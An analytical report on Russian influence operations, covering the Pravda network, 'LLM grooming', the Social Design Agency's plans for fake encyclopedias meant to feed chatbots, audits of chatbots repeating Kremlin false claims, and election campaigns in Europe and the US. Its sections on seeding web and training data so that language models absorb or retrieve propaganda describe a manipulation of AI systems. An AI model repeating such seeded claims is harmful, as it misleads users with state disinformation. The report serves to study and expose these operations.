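Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to China's government. Influencing chatbots through their training data can therefore work, and it should work best for a government that produces much of the text in a language. The Pravda network would struggle to produce that large a share of English text.

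In their own experiment, Li and colleagues asked four models which country various disputed territories belonged to, and gave them articles from one country's state media to consult. The answers shifted toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. The most capable of the four models was GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may be harder to sway.

### What is the Pravda network?

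The Pravda network's sites publish only material copied and translated automatically from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. VIGINUM, which exposed the network in February 2024, traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

Many of the sites target a particular country, and others focus on NATO, Donald Trump or Emmanuel Macron. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports that the network has 370 sites, 286 of which were active in April 2026. The network publishes in more than fifty languages, including Scottish Gaelic, according to the wiki article *Pravda network*, which cites an investigation by The Times.

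The most common estimate of the Pravda network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The US non-profit counted the articles ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours and scaled the result up to all 97 sites it knew of. More than half of the articles in the sample came from one Serbian-language site, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The estimate is probably too low, because the site aimed at the United States was not in the sample and published more in two days than all ten combined. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, which uses data collected directly from the sites, counts more than 3.7 million articles.

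Very few people seem to read the Pravda network's sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) estimates monthly visitors at 955 for one English-language Pravda site and 1,006 for the NATO site, compared with 14.4 million for RT's website. The network's Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers, and its X accounts had 23.

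### Who are all the articles for?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network may be aimed at machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of material so that language models will absorb or find it and then repeat it. The researchers cited the tiny readership and the design of the sites, which have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The English-language site does, however, give crawlers a complete list of its pages.

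NewsGuard adds that John Mark Dougan, at the Moscow round table where he complained about Western models, also said that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is good evidence that at least one propagandist had thought of influencing AI models. But Dougan's known work is on CopyCop, so his remark is weak evidence of why someone else built the Pravda network.

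The American Sunlight Project itself suggests two other explanations. The operators may simply want to saturate the internet with pro-Russian material, or they may hope that people will believe a claim because they see it in several places. The network also helps banned Russian media get around EU sanctions, since a copy of an RT article on a Pravda site has a different web address. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes a February 2026 story that appeared in different languages on more than twenty of the sites and claimed, without evidence, that Zelenskyy had discussed the "catastrophic" state of the front with Belgium's prime minister.

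The dates also make it less likely that the network was created to influence chatbots. NewsGuard says it launched in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the Pravda-branded sites for Western countries began in June 2023, and most of the expansion came after that, so the operators could have adopted that goal after the launch.

Ordinary publishers also provide lists of pages for crawlers to help search engines, so the list is as consistent with an attempt to rank well on Google as with an attempt to influence AI. The two aims overlap, since chatbots with web search depend on search results.

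Some of the material has also reached Wikipedia, which AI developers use heavily. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. An editor who needs a source for a minor event may not notice that a Pravda article copies a Russian state media report.

### Project 2026: what SDA planned and what it built

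Influencing chatbots is an explicit aim in the leaked SDA files. Baker and Bengani describe a plan called Project 2026 for imitation encyclopedias, media outlets and think tanks that would shape the political information people get from search engines and chatbots.

The German part of the plan is the most explicit about AI. A document dated 15 January 2026 says that 200,000 pages already exist. It sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using them to "train" six AI platforms. An outsider can't train ChatGPT or Gemini, so this may mean getting chatbots to find the pages. The document doesn't name any of the sites, so the 200,000 figure rests only on the planners' claim.

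A proposal for Armenia described a copy of Wikipedia in which a leading politician's entry would include invented crimes. It was dated 14 April, less than eight weeks before the country's election on 7 June. Editors would track which pages drew the most readers and add Russia-friendly material to them. The proposal forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months and called for hosting the site in Turkey to hide the Russian connection.

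Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, all at one internet address. The sites contained pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia, and on at least one page someone had removed references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The hosting company suspended all three on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a frequent target of Russian false stories, decisively won Armenia's election.

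The evidence linking these sites to SDA is good but indirect. The company that hosted one of them had an office in Turkey, as the proposal required. Other sites, run by a group that a leaked brochure describes as working with SDA, credited that encyclopedia for pictures freely available elsewhere. But the three encyclopedias were registered in January, three months before the date on the proposal. SDA may have been seeking approval for something it had already started, or the proposal may describe a different site that was never built.

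At least one of the think tanks, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", exists as a website. It rewrites articles from real journals to fit Kremlin talking points. One piece summarises a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concludes that Europe faces an economic and political crisis, a claim that is not in the original paper.

Baker and Bengani give no example of a chatbot repeating anything from these sites. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that a copy of Wikipedia can last without many editors to keep it current. But even an outdated copy could be the only page that answers an obscure question in Armenian. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, thinks smaller languages are more at risk because AI companies may have too few specialists who can read them.

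### How often do chatbots repeat Russian claims?

Researchers have tested chatbots for Russian propaganda several times since early 2025, and their results seem to conflict. NewsGuard found in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in a third of their answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a test for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, and got 5%.

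*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, looked at which sources the chatbots cited. In the newest audit, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard in July 2026 to test chatbots on false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran.

| Audit | Design | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
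| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 false claims, 450 answers | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | Answers that confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 chatbots, 15 questions in 5 languages, 300 answers | Answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
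| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions, 180 answers | Answers that did not clearly debunk the claim | About 25% |

The 18% in the third row doesn't measure how often chatbots gave false answers, because a chatbot can cite RT and still reject what RT says. Only two links in that study led to the Pravda network, while others led to RT, Sputnik and sites with ties to Russian intelligence. Together with the figures on training data, this suggests that chatbots pick up more from Russia's established outlets than from the network supposedly built to influence them.

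The gap between 33% and 5% has a lot to do with the choice of questions. NewsGuard tests each false claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a "malign" request to produce misinformation. One of its leading questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" There was no ban, because Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim anyway, and many of those answers cited Pravda articles. A neutral version, such as "Did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", would have made it easier to answer no. A malign version would have been something like "Write a news report about Zelenskyy's ban on Truth Social."

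NewsGuard's audit of Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, shows how much the choice of prompts can change the result. Blachez found that, in English, the chatbot repeated false claims about the 2026 war in Iran in response to one of ten neutral questions, six of ten leading questions and eight of ten malign requests, for a headline figure of 50%. If the audit had left out the malign requests, as NPR's did, the figure would have been 35%, and with only neutral questions it would have been 10%.

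Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not publishing the full set. Their own study is more open but quite small. They put the same 13 prompts to each chatbot four times in each of two cities, so the 416 answers cover only 13 questions. Three of those were about claims the media had already widely debunked. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so its rate was well above the 5% average for all the chatbots.

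In NPR's test, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the error. But NPR tested only the six most popular chatbots and made no malicious requests, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is real. NewsGuard's broader audits, which cover false news on all subjects, show no steady progress. The share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, and was still above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The share rose partly because chatbots stopped refusing to answer. They declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025.

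NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which earlier audits had not done. Chatbots challenged false claims more often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. People who never use a chatbot may therefore be more exposed to false claims than people who do. Google objected that the questions were rare and atypical, which is probably true of all these audits.

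### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the false answers better than LLM grooming does. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, all to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories or came from NewsGuard's list. Answers about the three widely debunked claims cited no Pravda sites. The researchers say that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

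This is good evidence that the Pravda network has not changed chatbots' answers in general. It is weaker evidence about the network's effect on training data, because all four chatbots could search the web, as Alyukov and colleagues note in an appendix. The citations show what the chatbots found, which may differ from what their models had learned.

An operator can also groom chatbots by filling a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it applies to the Pravda network, which copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

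Their reply works less well for Storm-1516, because when its operators invent an event, no reliable page about it can exist until somebody debunks it. In 2026, the group falsely claimed that Chancellor Merz had bought a Boeing 747 to convert into a "doomsday plane" that could withstand nuclear fallout. The story first appeared on a fake European news site registered only a day earlier. Even when NewsGuard asked a neutral question, Le Chat confirmed the purchase and cited that site.

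NPR reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that models may do much better once fact-checks enter their training data. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (2025) published an informal retest of the Truth Social story. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the story false and linked to fact-checkers, who had had months to write about it. In the first few hours of a new story, a chatbot may have only the operators' own pages to draw on, and that is when people are most likely to ask whether the story is true.

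## Has the focus really moved from Ukraine to the United States and Europe?

Google's claim that Russia's influence operators are gradually turning back to the West could describe several changes. The operators may be running more operations against the United States and Europe than before. They may be running no more of these operations, but the West may get a larger share of their work because they do less elsewhere. Or they may be sending Western audiences different material, such as stories about immigration or corrupt politicians instead of the war.

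The West's share of operations can grow even if the number of operations against it does not. Suppose the operators run 100 operations against Western countries and 300 against Ukraine in one year, and 100 against each in the next. The Western share doubles from 25% to 50%, but Western countries face the same number of operations. An analyst could truthfully report a shift toward the West, but a German official who took that to mean more campaigns were coming would be mistaken.

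Since Google's June post gives no counts, a test of the claim has to rely on other people's data.

### The EU's count

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes regular reports on foreign information manipulation. The March 2026 edition, EEAS (2026), covers 540 incidents that the EEAS detected in 2025, containing about 43,000 pieces of content. An incident is a deceptive act by one or more actors, usually involving many posts.

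Ukraine was the most frequent target, with 112 incidents, followed by France with 107, Moldova with 94, Germany with 71, the United States with 51 and the United Kingdom with 36. But the counts for France and Germany add up to 178, well above Ukraine's total.

These figures count some incidents under more than one country. The totals for the 15 most targeted countries add up to 599, which is more than the number of incidents. A French-language video accusing President Zelenskyy of stealing French aid, for example, could count toward both Ukraine's total and France's.

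The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

EEAS (2024) provides an earlier year for comparison. It covers December 2022 to November 2023, when the operators' focus on the war should have been near its height.

| Target | Dec 2022 to Nov 2023 (750 incidents) | 2025 (540 incidents) |
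|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 160 (21%) | 112 (21%) |
| United States | 58 (8%) | 51 (9%) |
| Germany | 31 (4%) | 71 (13%) |
| France | 25 (3%) | 107 (20%) |
| Poland | 33 (4%) | 17 (3%) |

The table suggests a large shift toward France and Germany, almost no change for the United States and no decline in the focus on Ukraine, but the result for Ukraine depends on the denominator. In the earlier period, only about half of the incidents directly targeted a country or its representatives, 480 times in all. Ukraine accounted for a third of those 480, compared with less than a fifth of the country totals in 2025. On that measure, its share fell by more than two-fifths rather than holding steady.

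Two snapshots also reveal nothing about the year between them, and 2024 may have looked quite different from both.

### How the incidents get into the sample

The EEAS counts only some foreign influence operations. Its staff follow selected actors, known outlets and operations that others have already attributed, mainly on subjects that matter to the EU. They don't cover every region or language. Both editions warn that the sample is not representative. The 2024 edition says the number of cases had almost doubled in a year, largely because the service had adopted a better method for finding them.

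The comparison between Ukraine and the West also depends on which platforms researchers sample. In 2025, 88% of the material the EEAS recorded came from X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most other platforms. Many of the incidents aimed at Ukraine and Eastern Europe are on Telegram. Operation Overload, the campaign of fake videos under media logos, posts in Western European languages mostly on X and in Eastern European languages on Telegram. A sample drawn mainly from X will probably contain too much material aimed at French and German readers and too little aimed at Ukrainians.

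In the 2024 edition, channels used Telegram slightly more often than X. The two editions measure platform activity differently, so this doesn't prove that the monitoring changed. But if the service began to rely more on X, that alone could explain part of the apparent turn toward France and Germany.

The figures for AI are more informative. The EEAS found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents, or 27%, up 259% from 41 incidents in 2024. In the period covered by the 2024 edition, there were fewer than 20 among 750. Some of the growth may come from analysts learning what to look for, since the category now includes translated text and cloned voices as well as obvious fake pictures, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

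The AI count supports Google's statement that operators increasingly use AI, though it also includes Chinese operations. It doesn't show whether the focus has moved from Ukraine to the United States and Europe, because the report doesn't divide the 147 incidents by target.

### Signs of a turn toward Europe

Storm-1516, the campaign of staged scandals, is the best evidence that Western countries face more operations in absolute terms. The EEAS, which treats CopyCop as part of the campaign, reports that Storm-1516's output almost doubled in 2025. Its 453 websites belonged to five networks, aimed at German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. Recorded Future's separate count for 2025, in which France was CopyCop's main target, also supports this conclusion.

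*How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) suggests that Russian operations target Germany and France because they support Ukraine. American military aid to Ukraine fell by 99% in 2025, and Europeans stepped in. Germany became the largest military donor, at €9 billion, and Macron was among Kyiv's most prominent supporters. NewsGuard counted 34 false claims by Storm-1516 about the two countries between January 2025 and February 2026, with 274 million views.

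If this explanation is right, the campaign began targeting France and Germany because of the war, and its operators had not lost interest in Ukraine. NewsGuard's report describes these 34 claims as a shift to Ukraine's European allies, whereas Vlahčević Lisinski's headline describes them as an attack on Ukraine.

Some of the newer material does cover subjects other than the war. At the end of 2024 the Pravda network, which republishes Kremlin material in bulk, registered 26 new sections for particular countries and regions, including the Basque Country and Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The EEAS says they promoted autonomy and regional nationalism, subjects with no obvious connection to Ukraine, though it doubts that they reached many people in those places. The International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, likewise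 spent much of its effort on a "sovereignty index".

A story's subject still doesn't reliably show its purpose. Forged emails linked Macron to Jeffrey Epstein, and a false story claimed that Chancellor Merz's plane had injured an airport worker. Neither was about Ukraine, but both could weaken a leader who sends Ukraine weapons. An analyst would put them under Western domestic politics if sorting by subject, but might put them under the war if sorting by likely benefit to Moscow.

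### The evidence for the United States is weaker

Google names the United States first among the adversaries that Russian operators target. The EEAS reports a different shift in 2025, a "strategic recalibration" in which Russian campaigns that had focused on both the EU and the United States concentrated more on Europe. Russian messages about the EU were consistently hostile, but those about the United States were inconsistent.

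Both accounts may be correct. Google wrote in June 2026, nearly six months after the period covered by the EU report, when the approaching congressional elections gave the operators a reason to return to American audiences. The EEAS, as an EU body, would also naturally notice more of what is aimed at Europe. But its findings for 2025 contradict the idea that the operators turned toward "the United States and Europe" together.

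The Overload campaign produced more than 700 videos in 2025, at times 20 in a day. Nearly half of its videos impersonating media and institutions targeted Armenia and Moldova, while the shares aimed at France, Germany and Ukraine fell. But the campaign's total output rose significantly, so those three countries could still have received as many videos as before, or more.

Activity by Doppelganger, the campaign that copies news websites, was stable or slightly down in 2025, which also weighs against a general surge. The campaign added Hebrew speakers to its target audiences.

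Limited resources, which Google's analysts see as restricting covert campaigns, may become less of a constraint. The EEAS reports that Russia plans to spend 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion) on state-controlled media in 2026, 7% more than in 2025. This is not the budget for covert campaigns, but it gives no sign that Moscow is cutting spending on one audience to pay for another.

### Western publics were targets throughout the war

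The operators' own records show that many of them had not turned away from the West, as a turn "back" to it would imply. In July 2022, less than five months after the full-scale invasion, the Social Design Agency's founder noted a decision to concentrate on Germany. Doppelganger then sent false articles to German, French and American readers for years. New Geopolitics' *Illegal Doppelganger Operation* found that Doppelganger continued its usual pattern of posting in 2025, targeting the same three countries and Ukraine.

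Storm-1516 had a similar mix of targets from its early days. More than half of the operations in VIGINUM's sample, which ends in March 2025, attacked Western targets or Russian exiles rather than Ukraine.

The operators have also continued to target Ukrainians. In 2025 Doppelganger created copies of Ukrainian news sites, including Obozrevatel and UNIAN. Russian-language Telegram channels often used crude forgeries to try to make Ukrainians tired of the war and distrustful of the EU's support. One was a map, falsely attributed to the French armed forces, that supposedly showed how Ukraine's allies planned to divide up the country as repayment for their aid.

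Russian influence operations focused on Ukraine continued in 2026 with the help of AI. The Institute for the Study of War recorded suspected fake videos of Russian flag-raisings that appeared between June and August, during and after the month in which Google published its assessment. The videos refute press reports that the operators have moved on from Ukraine, but not Google's own claim, because Google expected such operations to continue.

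### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, between 19 and 23 Russian drones entered Polish airspace and NATO forces shot down four of them, according to the Center for Security Policy Studies' *From Airspace to Arson* (2025). Google studied how three pro-Russia operations reacted. Defence24's *Drones over Poland*, a detailed summary of that study, describes enough of the material for one to try sorting it.

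Two of the operations were the Pravda network and Doppelganger, which used the invented news brands Polski Kompas and Deutsche Intelligenz. The third was Niezależny Dziennik Polityczny (NDP, "Independent Political Daily"), a long-running campaign aimed at Poles and known for attacking NATO.

| Where it appeared | Claim | Brings in Ukraine or the war? | Criticises Poland, NATO or other Western governments? |
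|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | The drones lacked the range to have come from Russia | No | No |
| Pravda network | Polish and Baltic leaders used the incident to spoil US–Russian talks on the war | Yes | Yes |
| Pravda network | The incident may make Europe attend to its own defence instead of Ukraine's | Yes | No |
| Polski Kompas | Poles oppose their government's Ukraine policy as costly and dangerous | Yes | Yes |
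| Deutsche Intelligenz | NATO used the drones as a pretext to add forces in the region | No | Yes |
| NDP article | "War hysteria" distracts Poles from problems at home | No | Yes |
| NDP social media posts | Most Poles blame Ukraine, NATO or their own government | Yes | Yes |

Of the seven claims, four refer to Ukraine or the war, five criticise Western governments or NATO, and three do both. A researcher counting operations against Ukraine would therefore find a majority in this small set of texts, and so would one counting operations against the West.

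The claims contradict each other. The Pravda network questioned whether the drones were Russian, while Deutsche Intelligenz said Russia had warned about them. Google's analysts didn't treat the quick response as proof of coordination. The contradiction is easier to understand if several groups were each reacting to the news.

Google's study says the operators had four overlapping aims: to improve Russia's image, blame NATO and the West, reduce Poles' trust in their government, and weaken support for Ukraine. Polish experts emphasized different aims. The Council for Resilience (2025), which advises Poland's foreign minister, said on 11 September that the campaign targeted Western unity and trust in democratic institutions. *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland*, published by the Warsaw foreign policy institute PISM, stressed the claim that the drones were a "Ukrainian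 provocation" meant to drag NATO into the war. PISM thought this claim was meant to set Poles against Ukrainians and encourage European movements that want to end aid to Kyiv.

The campaign fits both readings, because telling Poles that their government was endangering them for Ukraine's sake could damage the government and Ukraine at once. Domestic disputes about Ukraine gave the operators more material of the same kind. DFRLab's *How social media manipulation fuels anti-Ukraine sentiment in Poland* (2025) traces a surge of misleading posts to two events, the drone incursion and President Karol Nawrocki's veto of a bill on support for Ukrainian refugees.

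Some stories are also hard to assign to a single region. In March and May 2026, stray Ukrainian drones apparently bound for Russia crashed in Latvia and Estonia. Pro-Russia sources then claimed that the Baltic countries had opened their airspace to help Ukraine attack Russia. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) found that the story never reached mainstream audiences in NATO countries and did best in Latin America and Africa. Analysts could therefore classify it under Europe for the countries it accused, Ukraine for the war effort it concerned, or the Global South for the audience it reached.

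### Which version of the claim survives?

The evidence best supports the claim that the number of false stories aimed at Western Europe has grown. Storm-1516 produced more false stories in 2025 than in 2024, and France and Germany became its main targets. The EEAS counts are consistent with this, but their sample relies heavily on X, which may exaggerate the change.

The claim that Russia now aims a larger share of all its operations at the West remains unproven. Ukraine's share in the EU data is either steady or falling, depending on how it is calculated, and much of Overload's growth came from targeting Armenia and Moldova. These counts also cannot show a return to pre-war habits, because the first EEAS report came out in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war.

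The themes have partly changed. Some campaigns aimed at Europeans are now about regional independence or politicians' private lives, but others still claim that Ukraine is ruining Europeans. As long as European governments pay for Ukraine's defence, campaigns against them will often serve Russia's war aims too. The EU's evidence from 2025 goes against Google's claim about the United States, and Google has published no stronger evidence for it.

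It is therefore safer to say that Russia has added European targets while continuing to target Ukraine than to say that it has shifted from Ukraine to the West. The more careful parts of Google's own post are also consistent with this. Recorded Future (2026) expects Russia to escalate its wider campaign in Europe over the next two years, including influence operations, sabotage and airspace violations. To test that forecast, researchers would have to monitor the same platforms every year and record each item's topic separately from its intended audience.

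## What have the campaigns done in recent European and American elections?

Russian operators and the researchers who track them are busiest around elections, so recent votes provide good evidence of what the campaigns do.

| Election | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 23 February 2025 | Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats came first; the far-right AfD doubled its share to 20.8% |
| Moldova | 28 September 2025 | The pro-EU governing party, PAS, kept its majority but lost eight seats |
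| Hungary | 12 April 2026 | Péter Magyar's TISZA party defeated Viktor Orbán |
| Bulgaria | 19 April 2026 | The party of former president Rumen Radev won |
| Armenia | 7 June 2026 | Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won |
| United States | 3 November 2026 | Democrats won both houses of Congress |

These results don't show what the operators achieved. Russian campaigns attacked Magyar, Pashinyan and PAS, and all three won, but they might have won by more without the attacks. A politician Moscow likes can also win for reasons that have nothing to do with Moscow. To measure an operation's effect, researchers would need to know how people would have voted without it.

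### Germany, February 2025

Germany voted seven months early because Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024. CopyCop's operators began registering their hundred or more German web addresses on 19 November. They were probably reacting to the news rather than following a long-standing plan.

Storm-1516 spread false stories accusing leading Greens of corruption and sexual misconduct, and a false story about Merz's mental health. Many of these stories appeared on sites filled with news rewritten by AI.

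In the last week of the campaign, the disinformation shifted from the candidates to the voting process. One set of fake videos claimed to show ballot papers in Leipzig with the AfD missing, and another claimed to show someone shredding AfD votes in Hamburg. Two days before the election, the interior ministry said the Leipzig videos appeared to come from Storm-1516.

In December 2025, almost ten months after the vote, the German government summoned the Russian ambassador and formally accused Russia of using Storm-1516 to try to influence the election. It also named the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank linked to Dougan, and said the GRU supported it. The government left open whether the campaign had changed any votes.

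It is hard to establish how many people saw the false claims before polling day. NewsGuard's figure of 274 million views covers false claims about both France and Germany up to February 2026, and most of that period came after the election.

The AfD, which opposes military aid to Ukraine, had already polled above 20% in January 2024, before most of the fake German sites existed. Its gains are therefore not clear evidence that the operators succeeded.

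### Moldova, September 2025

In Moldova, online deception was one part of a much larger effort. The country has about 2.4 million people, a large Russian-speaking minority and a government that wants to join the EU.

Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*, a report on Prigozhin's supposed human rights group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, found activity consistent with Storm-1516 before the parliamentary election. It did not go as far as attributing the activity to Storm-1516.

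The material also reached more platforms than it usually does in Western Europe. DFRLab's *Foreign and domestic* (2026), a study of elections in four former Soviet states, found Russian operations on TikTok, X, Facebook and Telegram. The operations reached large audiences even though the Moldovan authorities tried to limit them.

The effort also involved money and people inside Moldova. Many of the allegations concern Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman whom a Moldovan court convicted over a $1 billion bank fraud. Before the 2024 presidential election and EU referendum, police accused his network of sending money to about 130,000 Moldovans to buy their votes. In the week before the 2025 vote, police detained 74 people over an alleged plan to start riots. The electoral commission then barred two pro-Russian parties over suspected illegal funding.

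Vote buying can work without changing anyone's beliefs, whereas a fake video has to change what people believe or at least how strongly they feel about it. The evidence also differs, because investigators can follow a bank transfer to a named person, while a video's view count doesn't show whether the viewers were Moldovan.

Some schemes combined the two. In September 2025 a BBC journalist went undercover in a network that offered about $170 a month for posts against PAS on TikTok and Facebook. The organisers also offered money for a sham opinion poll, which they could later have used to cast doubt on the result. The network spread deceptive posts online, but it recruited, trained and paid its members much as a party's street organisation would.

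PAS won 55 of the 101 seats, down from 63 in 2021. Russian money, four years of war in neighboring Ukraine, high energy prices and ordinary disappointment with a government could each explain a loss of that size, and the result doesn't show which of them did.

### Hungary and Bulgaria, April 2026

Storm-1516 attacked Magyar, who was trying to replace Orbán, the EU leader who had been on the best terms with Moscow. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026), published two days before the vote, described a campaign against Magyar and TISZA that used invented media outlets, fake accounts and influencers who were probably paid.

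Unusually, the operators used a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. Such accounts promote whatever a customer pays for, so their involvement is weak evidence of their owners' politics. They can also make a post look popular without showing it to many Hungarians. Gnida Project found that the operators bought Facebook advertisements for Hungarian-language sites to reach voters.

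Orbán's own party and its allies also attacked Magyar frequently, sometimes with AI-generated material. Measuring the Russian campaign's effect would require separating it from the effect of this domestic campaign, which had more money and better-known outlets. Magyar's victory ended Orbán's sixteen years in power.

Bulgaria's result a week later was more welcome in Moscow, because Radev had opposed sending arms to Ukraine. He had been among the country's most popular politicians for years, and the previous government had resigned after mass protests over its budget and corruption. Those are strong reasons for a change of government even without Russian interference, though a contractor could easily claim some credit in a progress report.

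### Armenia, June 2026

Armenia was once Russia's close ally, but Pashinyan has been moving it toward the EU. The fake Green Party's story about French nuclear waste was typical of the material because it made a Western partner look dangerous. Russian words left in some Armenian articles suggest the operators used automatic translation.

DFRLab found that Telegram was the main channel for attacks on Pashinyan and that sites imitating real news outlets appeared in several operations. DFRLab (2026) also describes how campaigns in the region exploited unresolved territorial conflicts at election time. The subject is especially painful in Armenia because Azerbaijan took control of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 and nearly all of its Armenian population fled.

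DFRLab's data on X mostly cover posts in English, and there are no comparable figures for the Telegram channels and Armenian-language sites that voters were more likely to see.

The Social Design Agency's proposed Armenian copy of Wikipedia would probably have come too late to matter much, because even if it had gone to plan, it would not have reached its target for visitors until after Armenians had voted.

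### What US intelligence concluded about the midterms

On 18 September 2026, less than seven weeks before the congressional elections, *The New York Times* reported on classified US assessments of a new Russian campaign. According to NV's summary of the report, *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), the agencies had concluded in recent months that the Kremlin had authorised another online operation to amplify divisions among Americans.

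The word "authorised" implies that somebody in the Kremlin made a decision about the midterms. Google's June post gave no evidence of such a decision. Because the agencies' assessments are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies had seen an order or inferred one from the activity.

The finding also doesn't show that Russia had turned back to the United States. Declassified assessments describe Russian influence operations in every federal election cycle since 2016, including those during the war, so a campaign in the autumn of 2026 would be expected even without a change in focus. US officials told the newspaper that this campaign seemed less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with a growing focus on the United States.

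Congress received an updated assessment in October. Two senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, discussed it with reporters on 21 October, saying Russia was trying to harm their party and weaken confidence in the vote (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Himes said the Russians were "throwing everything out there to generate a sense of chaos and anarchy". China, Iran and North Korea were also trying to influence Americans.

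The two lawmakers belong to the party they described as the victim, and the public can't read the document. But their account was not entirely partisan. They also said that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had supported Ukraine, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). DiMolfetta notes in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026) that they reported better access to intelligence under Jay Clayton, President Trump's intelligence chief.

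The fakes that researchers publicly described that autumn attacked Democrats. The operators may also have attacked Republicans who support Ukraine without anyone reporting it, or they may have cared more about which party controlled Congress than about any one member's record on the war.

Both assessments distinguished influence, which means trying to affect what voters think, from interference, which means tampering with votes or the systems that count them. The agencies found a good deal of influence activity but no sign of interference.

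*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports on a classified review of the 2024 presidential election. The review found no evidence that a foreign power had successfully interfered, but it also found that Russia had run the most significant influence campaign, to help Trump and damage Kamala Harris. The lack of evidence of successful interference doesn't mean that the campaign had no effect on anyone's opinion.

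### Fake celebrities with fake audiences

Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, issued the first public warnings in early September. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that the project found AI-made videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The clips carried the logos of real news organisations, the usual method of Operation Overload, which Bot Blocker calls Matryoshka.

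Two waves of similar videos followed on X and Bluesky in mid-September. Some imitated CNN, the BBC or *The New York Times*. The videos made false or unsupported claims about Democratic Senate candidates, including accusations of corruption and antisemitism. Some used gay and transgender rights as a theme. NV lists targets in nine states, including Georgia, Texas, Maine and Alaska. The research company Graphika also attributed these videos to Overload.

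Sources disagree about who made the celebrity clips. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) links them to Storm-1516 and quotes an analyst who calls deepfakes of celebrities and candidates that campaign's main strength. Overload is the better fit, given the media logos and the attributions by Bot Blocker and Graphika. Some confusion was likely because both campaigns were publishing fake videos about the same party on the same platform.

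A Bloomberg investigation in October found that the operators had inflated the audience numbers that made many of the posts look popular. According to Meduza, a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts. When real people watch a video, interest fades gradually and some viewers react.

The operators may have hoped that a high view count would draw people to a clip or lead X's software to promote it. A high count would also look good in a report to whoever was paying them. The finding is a reason to distrust raw view counts for other Russian campaigns, including older ones that researchers measured before anyone had checked for this trick.

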